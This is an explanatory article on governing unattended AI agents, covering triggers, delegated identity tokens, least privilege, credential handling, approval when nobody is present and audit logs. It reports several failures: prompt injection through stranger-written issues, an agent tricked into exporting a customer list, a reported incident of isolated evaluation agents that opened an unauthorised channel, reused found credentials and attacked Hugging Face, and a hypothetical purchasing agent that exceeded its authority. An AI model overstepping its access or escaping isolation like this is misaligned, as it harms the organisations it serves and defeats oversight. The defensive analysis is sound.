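# Access governance and audit logging for AI agents started by schedules and webhooks

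## How a schedule or a webhook starts an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and other software carries it out, for example by reading a file, editing code or posting a message. In joint security guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain distinguish agents from generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. An agent reasons, plans and acts on other systems without waiting for a person at each step.

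Many AI agents start when someone types a request. Others start with nobody present, at a scheduled time or when a stranger files a bug report, and use credentials that someone supplied weeks earlier. The stored rule that starts such an agent is called a trigger. It may follow a schedule or respond to a webhook (a web request that one service sends to another when something happens), a deliberate call from another program (an API call), or an event in a code repository. Access governance determines which accounts the agent can use and for what. Audit logging records what the agent did so that other people can check it later.

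A very small event can start an agent. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account of one company's system, describes triggers for edited documents, chat messages, tickets and schedules. It also describes a trigger that fires when a member of staff adds a particular emoji reaction to a chat message, after which the agent turns the thread into a ticket.

### An agent for issues and dependencies

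For example, a software team keeps its code in a GitHub repository. Users report problems by opening issues. Anyone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. The team gives one agent two jobs. When someone opens an issue, a webhook starts the agent, which triages the issue by reading it, choosing labels and leaving a comment. Every night at 02:00, a schedule starts the same agent to check for newer versions of the external libraries the code uses and open pull requests for the updates.

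For this the team has to store credentials where a run can use them:

- a repository token that can read the code and the issues
- permission to write labels and comments on issues
- permission to push a new branch and open a pull request
- a key for the language model, since GitHub, for one, requires a separate secret for each model provider's agent
- a token for the private package registry that holds some of the team's libraries

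The receiving service uses a webhook secret to check that an event is genuine, and the agent never needs that secret.

Triage needs only the read token, the issue permission and the model key. If the team gives both jobs every credential and permission, a stranger's bug report starts a process that could push code. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Labelling issues fits that advice easily. Dependency updates fit it less well because a merged update puts other people's code into the team's product, although a maintainer still has to merge it.

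### From saved rule to recorded run

GitHub (2026) released GitHub Agentic Workflows, its product for such jobs, in public preview on 11 June 2026. In this product, the triage trigger starts as a Markdown file. The settings at the top, listed in GitHub's *Frontmatter* reference, specify the event, the permissions, the model provider, the tools, the network addresses the run may reach and the kinds of change it may make. The rest of the file contains instructions in plain English. A compiler turns the file into a workflow for GitHub Actions, the company's existing automation service. The file must be recompiled after a change to the settings, but GitHub loads the instructions at run time, so edits to them apply from the next run.

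Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, collects much the same material through a web form. To create what Anthropic calls a cloud scheduled task, an author writes a prompt and selects repositories, a model, an environment with network rules, and "connectors" to outside services such as Slack. The form includes all of the author's connectors by default, so an author who doesn't remove the unneeded ones gives the task more access than it needs. A trigger definition consists of everything saved with the trigger that affects a run, including any files it refers to.

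When a user opens an issue, the matching trigger in GitHub's *Triggers* reference is an `issues` event of type `opened`. Its payload includes the issue's title and text, so the person who reported the bug has written part of what the agent will read. The nightly job has no such payload. Its start time can also be inexact. Anthropic warns that runs set for the exact hour can begin several minutes late, and GitHub recommends "fuzzy" schedules that scatter start times to spread the load. A team that wants a fixed 02:00 schedule in GitHub's system writes `0 2 * * *`, which uses UTC.

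Some events produce no run at all. Anthropic drops GitHub events above an hourly cap until the hour resets.

When an event matches, the service opens a session. Claude Code opens a new cloud session for each event, with a fresh copy of every selected repository and the saved prompt as the assignment. A caller who starts the task through its API can add text, such as the body of an alert. That text arrives inside a block that labels it as untrusted data and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. The label is a defence against prompt injection, in which an agent follows an outsider's text as if its operator had written it.

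The session also needs the stored credentials, and designs differ in how much they expose these to the agent. A Claude Code run acts through the creator's own linked accounts. In the design GitHub describes, a proxy holds the tokens and the agent never sees them.

The agent then works in a loop. The model processes the prompt and generates a tool call, perhaps a search for similar issues. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to generate the next one. GitHub allows 500 of these turns by default and stops the agent's step after 20 minutes unless the author or the organisation has set another limit.

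A run's effects appear in other systems, as a label in the issue tracker, a branch and a pull request in the repository, or an email to the project's followers. A Claude Code run pushes its own branch, whose name normally begins with `claude/`. GitHub's agent has read-only access by default and only proposes a change. A separate job with its own permissions then checks the proposal and applies it, in a process called a staged write.

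Finally, the run leaves behind a set of files as a record. GitHub's *Artifacts* reference lists these files, which include the exact prompt, the agent's logs, a log of permitted and refused network connections, and a list of the items written. GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* describes a command that builds a report from these files or compares one run with another, which helps when a job that used to behave well starts behaving oddly.

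### Four documented designs

Two other products divide the work differently. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, a routine connects one trigger to one existing agent. Microsoft's *Automate agents with routines (preview)* is the source for most of the Foundry details below. Paperclip manages a group of agents as if they were a company's staff. According to its *Routines* reference, a trigger normally creates an issue for an agent, and assigning the issue wakes the agent.

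| Product | What can fire a run | What the author saves | What the run history holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code cloud scheduled tasks, formerly routines | Schedule, at most hourly; API call; GitHub events such as pull requests and releases | Prompt, repositories, environment, model, connectors | Full session transcript; outcome (succeeded, failed or cancelled) |
| GitHub: GitHub Agentic Workflows | Schedule; issue, pull-request and comment events; completion of another workflow; manual start | Event, permissions, model provider, tools, network rules, permitted writes, time limit, instructions | Exact prompt, settings, agent logs, network log, list of items written |
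| Microsoft: Foundry routines | One-time timer; recurring schedule, at most every five minutes | Trigger, agent to call, input, on/off state | Input, output, trigger type, start and end times, status, errors, link to the trace |
| Paperclip: Paperclip routines | Schedule; webhook; API call | Assigned agent, title and instructions, variables, project, rules for overlapping and missed runs | Source, trigger, payload, linked issue, status, failure reason, completion time |

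GitHub's and Paperclip's products can directly handle both the nightly job and the issue-triggered job in the example. Claude Code can run the nightly job, and a small relay program could pass it the text of each issue through the API trigger. Foundry can run only the nightly job for now. Microsoft's *RoutineTriggerType type* shows that Foundry's client library already contains a `github_issue` trigger type, but the preview offers no event-based triggers. Anthropic and Microsoft both call their features previews, so these details may change.

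The Foundry row is short because the model, instructions, tools and identity belong to the agent, which exists separately from the routine. Someone can therefore change what happens at 02:00 without editing the routine. For governance, the trigger definition has to include both the routine and the agent.

An agent can leave work unfinished even when its run is marked as successful. In Claude Code, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure. In Foundry, "Completed" means only that the agent's interface returned success for the request, and work that the agent started in the background may still be running. Foundry also makes up to three attempts to deliver a request by default, so one scheduled trigger can call the agent more than once. Paperclip's history includes "runs" that started nothing because another task was already active or the project was paused.

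### What a cron job and a chat session have that an unattended agent lacks

Cron, the standard scheduler on Unix computers, has started scripts at fixed times for decades, and those scripts also run unattended with powerful credentials. But a script's actions are fixed in advance. If the team had written its nightly update as a script, a reviewer could read the file and list the commands it might run, including those on rarely executed branches. An agent's definition states a task and some limits, and the model chooses the commands during the run, after it has read the repository and anything else it comes across.

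In sample figures on GitHub's product site, six runs of one issue-triage workflow took between 9 and 44 turns, and the longest stopped when it reached its spending cap. Whoever approves such a workflow definition approves a range of possible behaviour, and the run's permissions and limits restrict that range far more firmly than its prompt does. The contrast with cron has exceptions, since a careless cron script can download and execute code that no reviewer has seen, and GitHub's agent workflows can include fixed steps before and after the agent's part.

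In a chat session, the user is a safeguard because they can reject a proposed command that looks alarming. When a run starts at 02:00, somebody or something else has to make that decision. In Claude Code, this is usually a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval. After repeated blocks, the run stops and a question stays in the session until someone opens it, which may well be the next morning.

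Someone who saves a prompt agrees to a task, but not to every action the agent takes to complete it. Anthropic specifies that the saved prompt shows only that an authorised session on the account stored it earlier, and that it cannot serve as approval for actions during the run. Some designs involve a person again at particular points. GitHub can hold a run for manual approval before it begins, and Microsoft directs teams that need approval steps to a separate workflow product.

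### The trigger definition and the run

Most of the practices that organisations apply to this problem predate AI agents. Privileged-access management (PAM) is the practice of storing, issuing, limiting, recording and revoking powerful credentials. NIST, the US standards institute, uses PAM to mean privileged account management and includes service accounts, the identities that administrators create for software. The US General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022) also says that a "non-person entity" may own a privileged account. It lists access that affects the integrity of an application as one mark of a privileged user. An agent that can push code to a repository comes close to that description.

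Change control is the set of rules for who may propose, review, approve and apply a change to a system. It works well alongside a mutation log, which records every creation, update and deletion with the person responsible, the time, and the old and new values.

An organisation keeps an audit log of security-relevant events, such as sign-ins, credential use and permission changes, so that others can check them later. A trace is narrower and covers a single run step by step, with its model calls, tool calls, results and errors. More logging is not always welcome. The builder of the internal agent described earlier took care to keep any evidence of its activity in private chat channels out of the logs, for fear of losing the staff's trust.

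Access governance and audit logging apply to both the trigger definition and the runs it starts. A trigger definition lasts for months, and people edit it during that time. Each run lasts minutes and is not edited, but it is the part that accesses other systems. Paperclip's *Heartbeats & Routines* guide shows separate views for the two: one lists runs, another lists edits, pauses and changes of secret, and a third holds earlier revisions that a user can restore.

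Suppose a colleague edits the nightly prompt to tell the agent to update major versions as well as minor ones. That night's trace will show that the agent ran on time, used its normal credentials and opened a pull request that breaks the build. The mutation log should record who edited the prompt, when they did it and the old wording. If the prompt had stayed the same and the agent had been misled by a package's release notes, the mutation log would show nothing unusual, and an investigator would have to start from the trace.

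## Whose identity and authority an unattended run uses

When a nightly run tries to push a branch, the code host checks whether the account behind the request has permission, then records the account's name in its log. That account is the run's principal, meaning the human or machine identity under which a service authorises and records an action. Whoever saves the trigger chooses the principal, sometimes by accepting the product's default.

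If Dana, one of the maintainers, created the nightly trigger, the run could use Dana's own account, a service account that several jobs share, or a separate identity for the agent, with a record that Dana delegated the work to it.

| Identity the run uses | Name in the code host's log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own account | `dana` | Whether Dana or a program pushed the branch |
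| Shared service account | `build-bot` | Which job pushed it, and who answers for that job |
| The agent's identity, with a delegation | `dependency-agent`, acting for `dana` | Whether Dana wanted this particular change |

### Acting as the person who created the trigger

A Claude Code scheduled task belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with colleagues. Anthropic warns that anything the task does through its owner's GitHub identity or connectors appears as the owner. Pull requests carry the owner's GitHub user name, and Slack messages come from the owner's Slack account. The `claude/` prefix on the branch is a clue that software did the work, but a prompt can direct the run to push to a different branch.

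The run has Dana's authority as well as her name. GitHub normally applies branch protection rules according to the access she connected, so a rule that she can bypass doesn't stop the run either. If Dana is an administrator, her nightly job may be able to push to a branch where GitHub would refuse a push from an identical job created by a junior colleague.

*Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent tricked by a web page into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. The security team's monitoring shows an employee with valid access running an ordinary export. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, treats this as an old problem, credential sharing, in a new setting. Credential sharing undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it later. Dana could truthfully deny having pushed the branch, but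 a colleague who pushed one by hand could also falsely blame the agent.

The confusion seems common. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of IT and security workers, 68% could not tell an AI's actions from a human's. A vice-president of Indicio, a company that promotes verifiable credentials for agents, cited the figure in a webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Indicio*.

One advantage of using a person's account, according to Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, is that the access remains tied to someone who granted it, whereas a shared service credential erases that link. Auth0, which sells software for managing such grants, concedes that this does not fully solve the audit problem. Using a person's account suits personal work, such as a morning summary of Dana's own inbox, but it is a poor fit for dependency updates because they belong to the team.

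### Acting as a service account

Claude Tag, another Anthropic product, works in a company's Slack channels and can run scheduled jobs there. In a channel, it normally acts under its own identity. Anthropic lists the Claude GitHub App as the author of Claude Tag's commits and pull requests. In most other connected services, its actions appear under a service account the customer created for it. If Dana set up the nightly job this way, its pull requests would list the Claude GitHub App as the author instead of her.

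Personal connectors are an exception. When a task uses a member's own connector, it runs with that member's permissions, and the service records the action under that member's name. A single job could therefore open a pull request as Claude and edit a document as Dana, so anyone investigating it would have to know which connector the agent used at each step. Claude Tag also has several audit trails of its own, including one that shows administrators who created each scheduled job.

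A service account's name shows that software acted, but it identifies which software only if a single job uses the account. Teams in a hurry tend to reuse an account that already works. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that launches a purchasing agent on an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and its chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs don't provide a clear record of what happened.

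Shared authority can also reach people who were never supposed to have it. Claude Tag's scheduled jobs run with the channel's credentials, so a member of the channel may be able to get work done in a repository that they could not change themselves. This is known as the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a version of this problem. In the triage job, an agent with rights in the repository reads a bug report written by a stranger who has none.

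### A separate identity with a recorded delegation

NIST's August post recommends that organisations treat agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and bind these to the user or system that operates the agent. The usual tool for this is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. The software receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. An extension called token exchange, published in January 2020 as RFC 8693, can put two identities in one token. For the nightly job it could work like this:

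1. When Dana saves the trigger, she signs in to the company's identity service and agrees that the dependency agent may open pull requests on her behalf. The service stores this grant.
2. At 02:00 the scheduler starts the run. The software around the agent obtains one token that represents Dana, using the stored grant, and another that proves the agent's own identity.
3. It sends both to the identity service and asks for a token that will work at the code host. In this request Dana's token is the subject token and the agent's is the actor token.
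4. The identity service checks both tokens, and checks that its policy allows this agent to act for Dana. It then signs a new, short-lived token that names them both.
5. The software presents the new token to the code host. The host verifies the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the permissions, then creates the branch.

Decoded, the token from step 4 might contain the following:

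```json
{
  "iss": "company-identity-service",
  "aud": "code-host",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "dependency-agent" },
  "scope": "branch:create pull_request:create",
  "iat": 1796090400,
  "exp": 1796091300
}
```

The outer `sub` field names the subject, the person whose authority the run uses. The `act` field names the actor, here the agent. `iss` identifies the service that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the only service that should accept it. The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds since the start of 1970, equivalent to 02:00 and 02:15 UTC on 1 December 2026.

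This example assumes a code host that accepts such a token and logs both names. Many don't, and Darinor observes that most agent systems still impersonate their users. If the dependency agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the token can list both agents, one nested inside the other. But under RFC 8693, a service bases its access decision only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed for information.

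Dana is asleep during the run, so her name in the token is evidence of a decision she made when she saved the trigger, perhaps months ago. A company that wants a fresh decision can use CIBA, a different OAuth flow that sends a request to her phone and issues a token only if she approves, though most requests sent at 02:00 would expire.

The token's permissions are also much less specific than the job Dana had in mind. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "triage these tickets", an instruction that states a goal but that no service can check an action against. They propose an "authorization envelope", a structured record of which operations, objects and recipients a task may involve, how long it may run, and how far the agent may delegate it. An existing OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry some of this detail. Services still have no widely adopted vocabulary for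 describing a task's purpose, so `pull_request:create` permits both a careful minor update and a reckless major one.

The triage job also needs a subject, but no one person requests each run. The stranger who opens an issue cannot be the subject because they have no authority to delegate. The team could name the maintainer who created the trigger, or let the agent act only under its own identity and record its owner in a register. For work that belongs to a team, the second option is more accurate and less likely to break when people leave or change roles.

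### Workload identity

In step 2 the agent had to prove its own identity. The easy way is to store an API key, a long secret string, where the run can read it, but anyone who copies the key can then use it. NIST notes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files, Markdown files and logs, which coding agents routinely read.

Agents do use credentials they find. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident during cybersecurity evaluations of OpenAI agents. According to an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation group, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation set up an unauthorised communication channel, and around 700 of them then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other.

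Workload identity lets an agent prove its identity without a stored secret. A workload is a piece of software running in a particular place, such as the container that holds the nightly run. Because the platform started the container, it can issue a signed, short-lived statement identifying the workload. The identity service trusts the platform's signature and accepts the statement as proof of the agent's identity. SPIFFE is a widely discussed framework for such identities, and SPIRE implements it, checking each workload before issuing it an identity.

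Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping this first proof separate from permission to act. The platform's statement should only authenticate the run to the identity service. Permission to push a branch should come in a different token, issued after the service has evaluated the request. Otherwise the workload credential becomes another credential that grants broad access.

A thief can still copy a short-lived token and use it until it expires. Proof-of-possession methods such as DPoP tie the token to the rightful client's private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. These protections do little against an agent that misuses its own valid token. Workload identity proves that the expected software is running, but that software may be following a stranger's instructions. It may also miss an edited prompt if the platform doesn't check the prompt.

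### When the trigger's creator changes job or leaves

A scheduled task in Claude Code belongs to the account of the person who created it and uses that person's GitHub access. Suppose Dana sets up a nightly job and later resigns. Once the company cuts off her GitHub access, the job skips its runs, and after 72 hours without a connection it turns itself off. Her colleagues can't take it over, so one of them has to create a new one, without her prompt if nobody kept a copy. If the company forgets to close her accounts, the job may go on opening pull requests in her name after she has left.

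Under a shared service account, the job keeps running as before. This is convenient for a while, but the job becomes an orphaned trigger, one that can still fire though nobody is responsible for it. Claude Tag reduces the risk by letting anyone in the channel ask what is scheduled and have a job disabled, but this only works if someone is still in the channel and thinks to ask. Any task that relied on Dana's personal connectors is as fragile as the Claude Code one.

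With a separate agent identity, the company can end Dana's delegation and keep the agent. Once the identity service cancels her grant, the next token exchange fails, and any token already issued expires within 15 minutes. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent's identity can be registered, active, suspended or retired. The team would suspend `dependency-agent` until another maintainer accepts responsibility and grants a new delegation. If nobody does, the team retires the identity instead of deleting it, because deletion might destroy its records.

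A change of job is harder to handle because it may go unnoticed. If Dana moves to the payments team instead of resigning, her account stays open, so the Claude Code task keeps running, and a connector to the company's documents may now reach the payments team's files. Her delegation to the separate agent also remains valid unless someone has linked it to her role. SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across systems, could update other systems when she moves, but someone would still have to decide whether she should be responsible for her old team's dependencies.

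The agent can change as well. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities grow but its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval when an agent gains a new tool, and they list a change of prompt or model as a reason to revoke its access.

### NIST's work on agent identity

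NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is trying to turn these ideas into practical guidance. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), asked what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. It also asked how to give an agent minimal access when nobody can fully predict what it will need. It proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. One of its three possible test cases was agents in software development and deployment, which would cover both of the team's jobs.

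The public response came to around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said more of them favoured extensions. The centre decided to cover consumer agents, which the concept paper had left for later.

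On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not fully meet every principle.

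The project has yet to produce its main result, a practice guide with example systems built in NIST's laboratory. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback now welcome at any time. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, referred to a planned demonstration project. A company that wants separate agent identities today can follow the principles, but it has no tested NIST design to copy.

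### The cost of separate identities

Separate identities let a team stop one agent without stopping anything else. If the nightly job starts opening bad pull requests, the team can suspend `dependency-agent` without disabling Dana's account or `build-bot`, which the other jobs use. The team can also give the triage agent fewer permissions than the update agent. Joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies recommends a distinct identity for every agent, and a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech adds that each agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do.

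The main argument against them is the number of identities to manage. Indicio's vice-president cited a Palo Alto Networks survey that found about 71 agents for each employee. A company of 500 people would then have 35,500 agents, and spending five minutes a year reviewing each one would take nearly 3,000 hours. In @IT's *企業が知らない“野良ID”、「想定よりはるかに多い」*, the chief executive of the identity company SailPoint mentions forecasts of 100 or even 1,000 non-human identities for every human one. He adds that trials at client companies always find far more agents and other non-human identities than the client expected. Both companies profit from concern about agent identities, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion, but even a tenth of 71 agents per employee would mean many ownership records to keep up to date.

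Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance also drives people to create "shadow agents", unregistered agents that run on borrowed logins or shared keys. If Dana has to wait three weeks for an agent identity, she could instead run the job under her own name the same afternoon. Registration therefore has to be quick, ideally quicker than the workaround.

Much of the overhead depends on how many separate identities a company gives its agents. Creating a permanent identity for every run would add hundreds of identities a year for the nightly job alone. Surapani and colleagues favour a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions. For the team, that could mean two identities, one for triage and one for updates, each with a named maintainer and a fresh token for each run.

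At that scale, a separate agent identity looks a lot like a well-kept service account. Bradshaw argues that agents need more. Surapani and colleagues argue the same, because a conventional service account runs a stable program while an agent chooses its actions as it goes. That difference is a good reason to limit and review the account more closely, but it doesn't require a new kind of account. A delegated token mainly adds the name of the person whose authority the run used, which the code host can record beside each action. If the host can't read that field, a service account used by only one trigger, with its current owner listed in a register, provides most of the same benefit.

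## Limiting what an unattended run can do

If the nightly job has its own identity, it can have less access than any maintainer. Privileged-access management offers several ways to reduce that access further. Administrators developed these methods for people and predictable scripts, but some suit agents well, since a program can easily request a fresh credential every night. Approval by a second person is harder because that person is asleep when the job runs at 02:00.

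### Keeping secrets away from the agent

A credential vault stores encrypted secrets and releases each one only to an approved requester. The team can keep the token for its private package registry there instead of in a configuration file, where a coding agent could easily find it. But many systems then copy the secret into the run's environment variables, which are named values that programs in the session can read, and the agent may be able to read them too.

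Microsoft (2026) found this weakness in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's agent inside GitHub's automation service. The Action removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but didn't protect the agent's file-reading tool in the same way, so the tool could open a system file listing the environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. A stranger's issue or comment could therefore have led the agent to expose the key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128.

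A proxy avoids the problem by adding the secret after a request has left the agent's environment. In the nightly job, the agent would request a library without sending a token. The proxy would check the destination, attach the registry token and forward the request.

Proxies are better at preventing the theft of a key than its misuse, because an agent that can't read the key can still send any request the proxy accepts. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that its proxy for model traffic is not a separate check on other code already running in the agent's container. A malicious package could spend some of the team's model budget during the run, but it couldn't copy the key and use it the next day.

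### Granting only what each job needs

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, lists least privilege as control AC-6. Under it, an organisation gives users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Because the control covers processes, it applies to both of the team's jobs. Its optional enhancements include periodic reviews of privileges and logging of privileged functions.

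Nobody can predict every file an agent will need to read, but the team can still set firm outer limits. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the settings for the triage job might include these:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [issues]
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, feature, question]
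    max: 2
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The agent can read the repository and its issues. It can propose one comment and up to two labels from a list of three. It cannot propose a code change.

The `min-integrity` line sets how trusted an author must be before the agent can read their content through GitHub's tools. On public repositories, GitHub normally requires the `approved` level, which covers owners, members and collaborators but excludes strangers. A triage agent has to read strangers' issues, so the team gives up this protection and relies more on the other limits.

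Without the line `allowed-repos: current`, the agent could read every repository that its token could reach, according to the documentation in May 2026. With the standard token, that meant the current repository and public ones. But GitHub also uses a secret named `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, if one exists, even when the workflow file doesn't mention it. If Dana adds a broad token under that name so that the nightly job can read a private library, the triage job in the same repository could gain the same access, even though its own file hasn't changed.

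Filters can narrow the access that a token gives but never expand it, as GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains. The team should therefore choose a narrow token first and treat the filter as a second barrier, in case someone later replaces the token with a broader one.

### Issuing a credential for each run

A standing credential is valid for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the nightly run takes 12 minutes and its credential exists only during the run, the credential is valid for 12 × 365 = 4,380 minutes a year, or 73 hours, which is 1/120 of the time. With the 15-minute token from the earlier example, the total rises to about 91 hours unless the identity service revokes the token when the run finishes. Either way, a thief who finds last night's token in a log at noon can't use it.

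GitHub has moved in this direction. Its workflows once needed a personal access token, a key tied to a person's account that someone has to store and replace. DevOps.com's *Tag* page for the product reports that workflows can now use the built-in GitHub Actions token instead. For access to other repositories, GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* favors a GitHub App, a separate software identity, partly because its tokens rotate automatically.

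The triage job benefits less. If users open 20 issues a day and each run takes six minutes, its credentials are live for 730 hours a year, ten times as long as the nightly job's. A stranger can also open an issue to start a run, and so choose when the credentials are live.

These figures measure exposure to theft between runs, but not what an agent can do during a run, when the token's expiry time may not limit how long the agent has access. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* describes a gateway that connects an agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The gateway can obtain short-lived tokens, attach them to the agent's requests and replace each one about 60 seconds before it expires. A stolen token soon stops working, but a run that has gone wrong keeps receiving new ones until it ends, so the run's own time limit matters more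 in that case.

A more fundamental limit of just-in-time access is that nobody reviews an unattended run's request when it is made. In a traditional PAM system, a colleague can question and refuse an administrator's request for temporary access. When a scheduler makes the request, the identity service grants it because somebody approved the arrangement months earlier. In GitHub's system, the workflow setting `id-token: write` lets a run request signed identity tokens. Anyone who can edit or fire the trigger therefore controls the credential, and that ability is a standing privilege even if no credential exists between runs.

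An attack in November 2026 exploited this in ordinary automated workflows, without any AI agent. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to push a malicious script into tens of thousands of repositories. The script ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent the attacker secrets and cloud credentials. GitHub gave the altered workflows the same credentials as the originals, so the attacker didn't need to break into a vault. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts. Some had write access to projects they didn't own, and the attacker opened 10,431 pull requests in those projects.

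The script also created long-lived AWS keys. A credential that expires in 12 minutes but can create other credentials may give an attacker access for years. The nightly job should therefore have no permission to create keys, change roles or add users, even if its own token is short-lived.

### Recording sessions and withdrawing access

PAM products often record an administrator's session, sometimes as a video of the screen. For an agent, the equivalent is a transcript and logs from the systems around it. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes logging at the firewall, the model proxy and the tool gateway, plus a record inside the agent's container of sensitive actions such as reading environment variables. A person can watch an administrator's session live and cut it off, but only an automatic rule, such as a spending cap or a time limit, can stop an agent's run when nobody is watching. The recording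 then mainly helps people investigate afterward.

A team withdrawing access has to turn off the trigger first, because if it only revokes the current run's token, the next scheduled run will request another. In Claude Code, the owner of a scheduled task can pause it with a switch, and deleting its API token takes effect immediately. Anthropic also lets the owner of a company account turn off scheduled tasks for everyone, including existing ones. This is a blunt measure, but it helps when a suspicious task belongs to a colleague who is on holiday and nobody else can open it.

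After that, the team should end any active run, revoke its credentials and look for access that the run created. In the November attack, for example, the script changed the rules for AWS roles so that any AWS account could use those roles, and it added new sign-in credentials to applications in Microsoft's cloud. Help Net Security warns that both changes remain even after every secret is replaced, so somebody has to find and undo them in each affected cloud account.

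### Approval when nobody is present

When an unattended run reaches an action that would normally need a person's consent, the system can follow an approval someone gave in advance, let a classifier decide, hold the action in a queue, or refuse it.

Advance approval usually takes the form of access. If Dana leaves her Slack connector in a Claude Code task, the run can use it, including to post messages. Writing the approval into the prompt doesn't work the same way, because Anthropic doesn't count the saved prompt as consent. If Dana writes "you have my permission to push to the main branch", that doesn't count as her approval when the run needs permission at 02:00. This rule is sensible because Dana wrote the sentence before she knew what the run would find, and because otherwise anyone who could edit the prompt could approve their own actions.

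The classifier handles most of the remaining decisions. The person who sets up a scheduled task doesn't choose a permission mode, and new runs on Anthropic's cloud normally start in "auto mode", which uses the classifier. After a single block, the run continues and the agent can try another route. This helps if the first attempt was clumsy, but it also gives a misdirected agent another chance. The run stops until someone answers if blocks are repeated or if an action matches an "ask rule", which marks actions that always need an answer. If the organisation has turned auto mode off, the run keeps whichever permission mode it started in, so a nightly job could begin to stall after an administrator changes that setting.

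The type of trigger can also affect whether a run needs approval. In "Accept edits" mode, a scheduled run may publish a new web page, visible only to the task's owner, without asking. If an API call or a GitHub event started the run, Claude Code asks first. Outsiders can influence those events more easily than they can influence a clock, which is probably a good reason to treat them differently.

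A question that waits overnight can become outdated. If Dana answers at 09:00, she is approving an action that made sense seven hours earlier, and her colleagues may have changed the repository since then. A pull request is a better way to hold the action for approval because it contains the exact proposed change, which she can compare with the current code. According to GitHub's *actions Archives* (2026), pull requests created by GitHub's Actions bot can run automated tests and other workflows only after a person approves. For the nightly job, a maintainer therefore approves the tests in the morning, waits for the results and then reviews the update.

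The team could also hold issues in a queue until a maintainer approves them for the triage agent. GitHub's gateway can raise an issue's trust level once it has a particular label, such as `safe-for-agent`, which a maintainer could add after reading the issue. However, the maintainer would already have done much of the triage by then.

Refusing a request is the simplest option, and it doesn't require anyone to be awake. By default, a Claude Code run can't connect to internet addresses outside an approved list, and a blocked request returns an error. Refusal occasionally leaves a job unfinished.

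This team can decide how to handle each action by how easily someone could undo it. Labels are easy to correct, so advance approval is enough. Dependency updates can wait in pull requests. The system should refuse to delete anything, change permissions or publish new releases, since neither job needs to do so. The classifier then handles only a few doubtful cases, such as whether to run an installation command that a package's documentation suggests.

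### GitHub's design for containing an agent

GitHub designed its agent product around a threat model in which the agent tries to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through channels its operators didn't intend, and misuse the channels it does have. Ordinary GitHub Actions jobs are much more permissive. By default, everything in a job has the same level of trust, so one program can find keys that another program needs.

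The design has three layers. The bottom layer uses a virtual machine and separate containers to isolate the parts of the system. The middle layer is configuration, which sets which parts start, how they connect and which tokens each receives. The top layer divides the work into stages and controls what may pass from one stage to the next.

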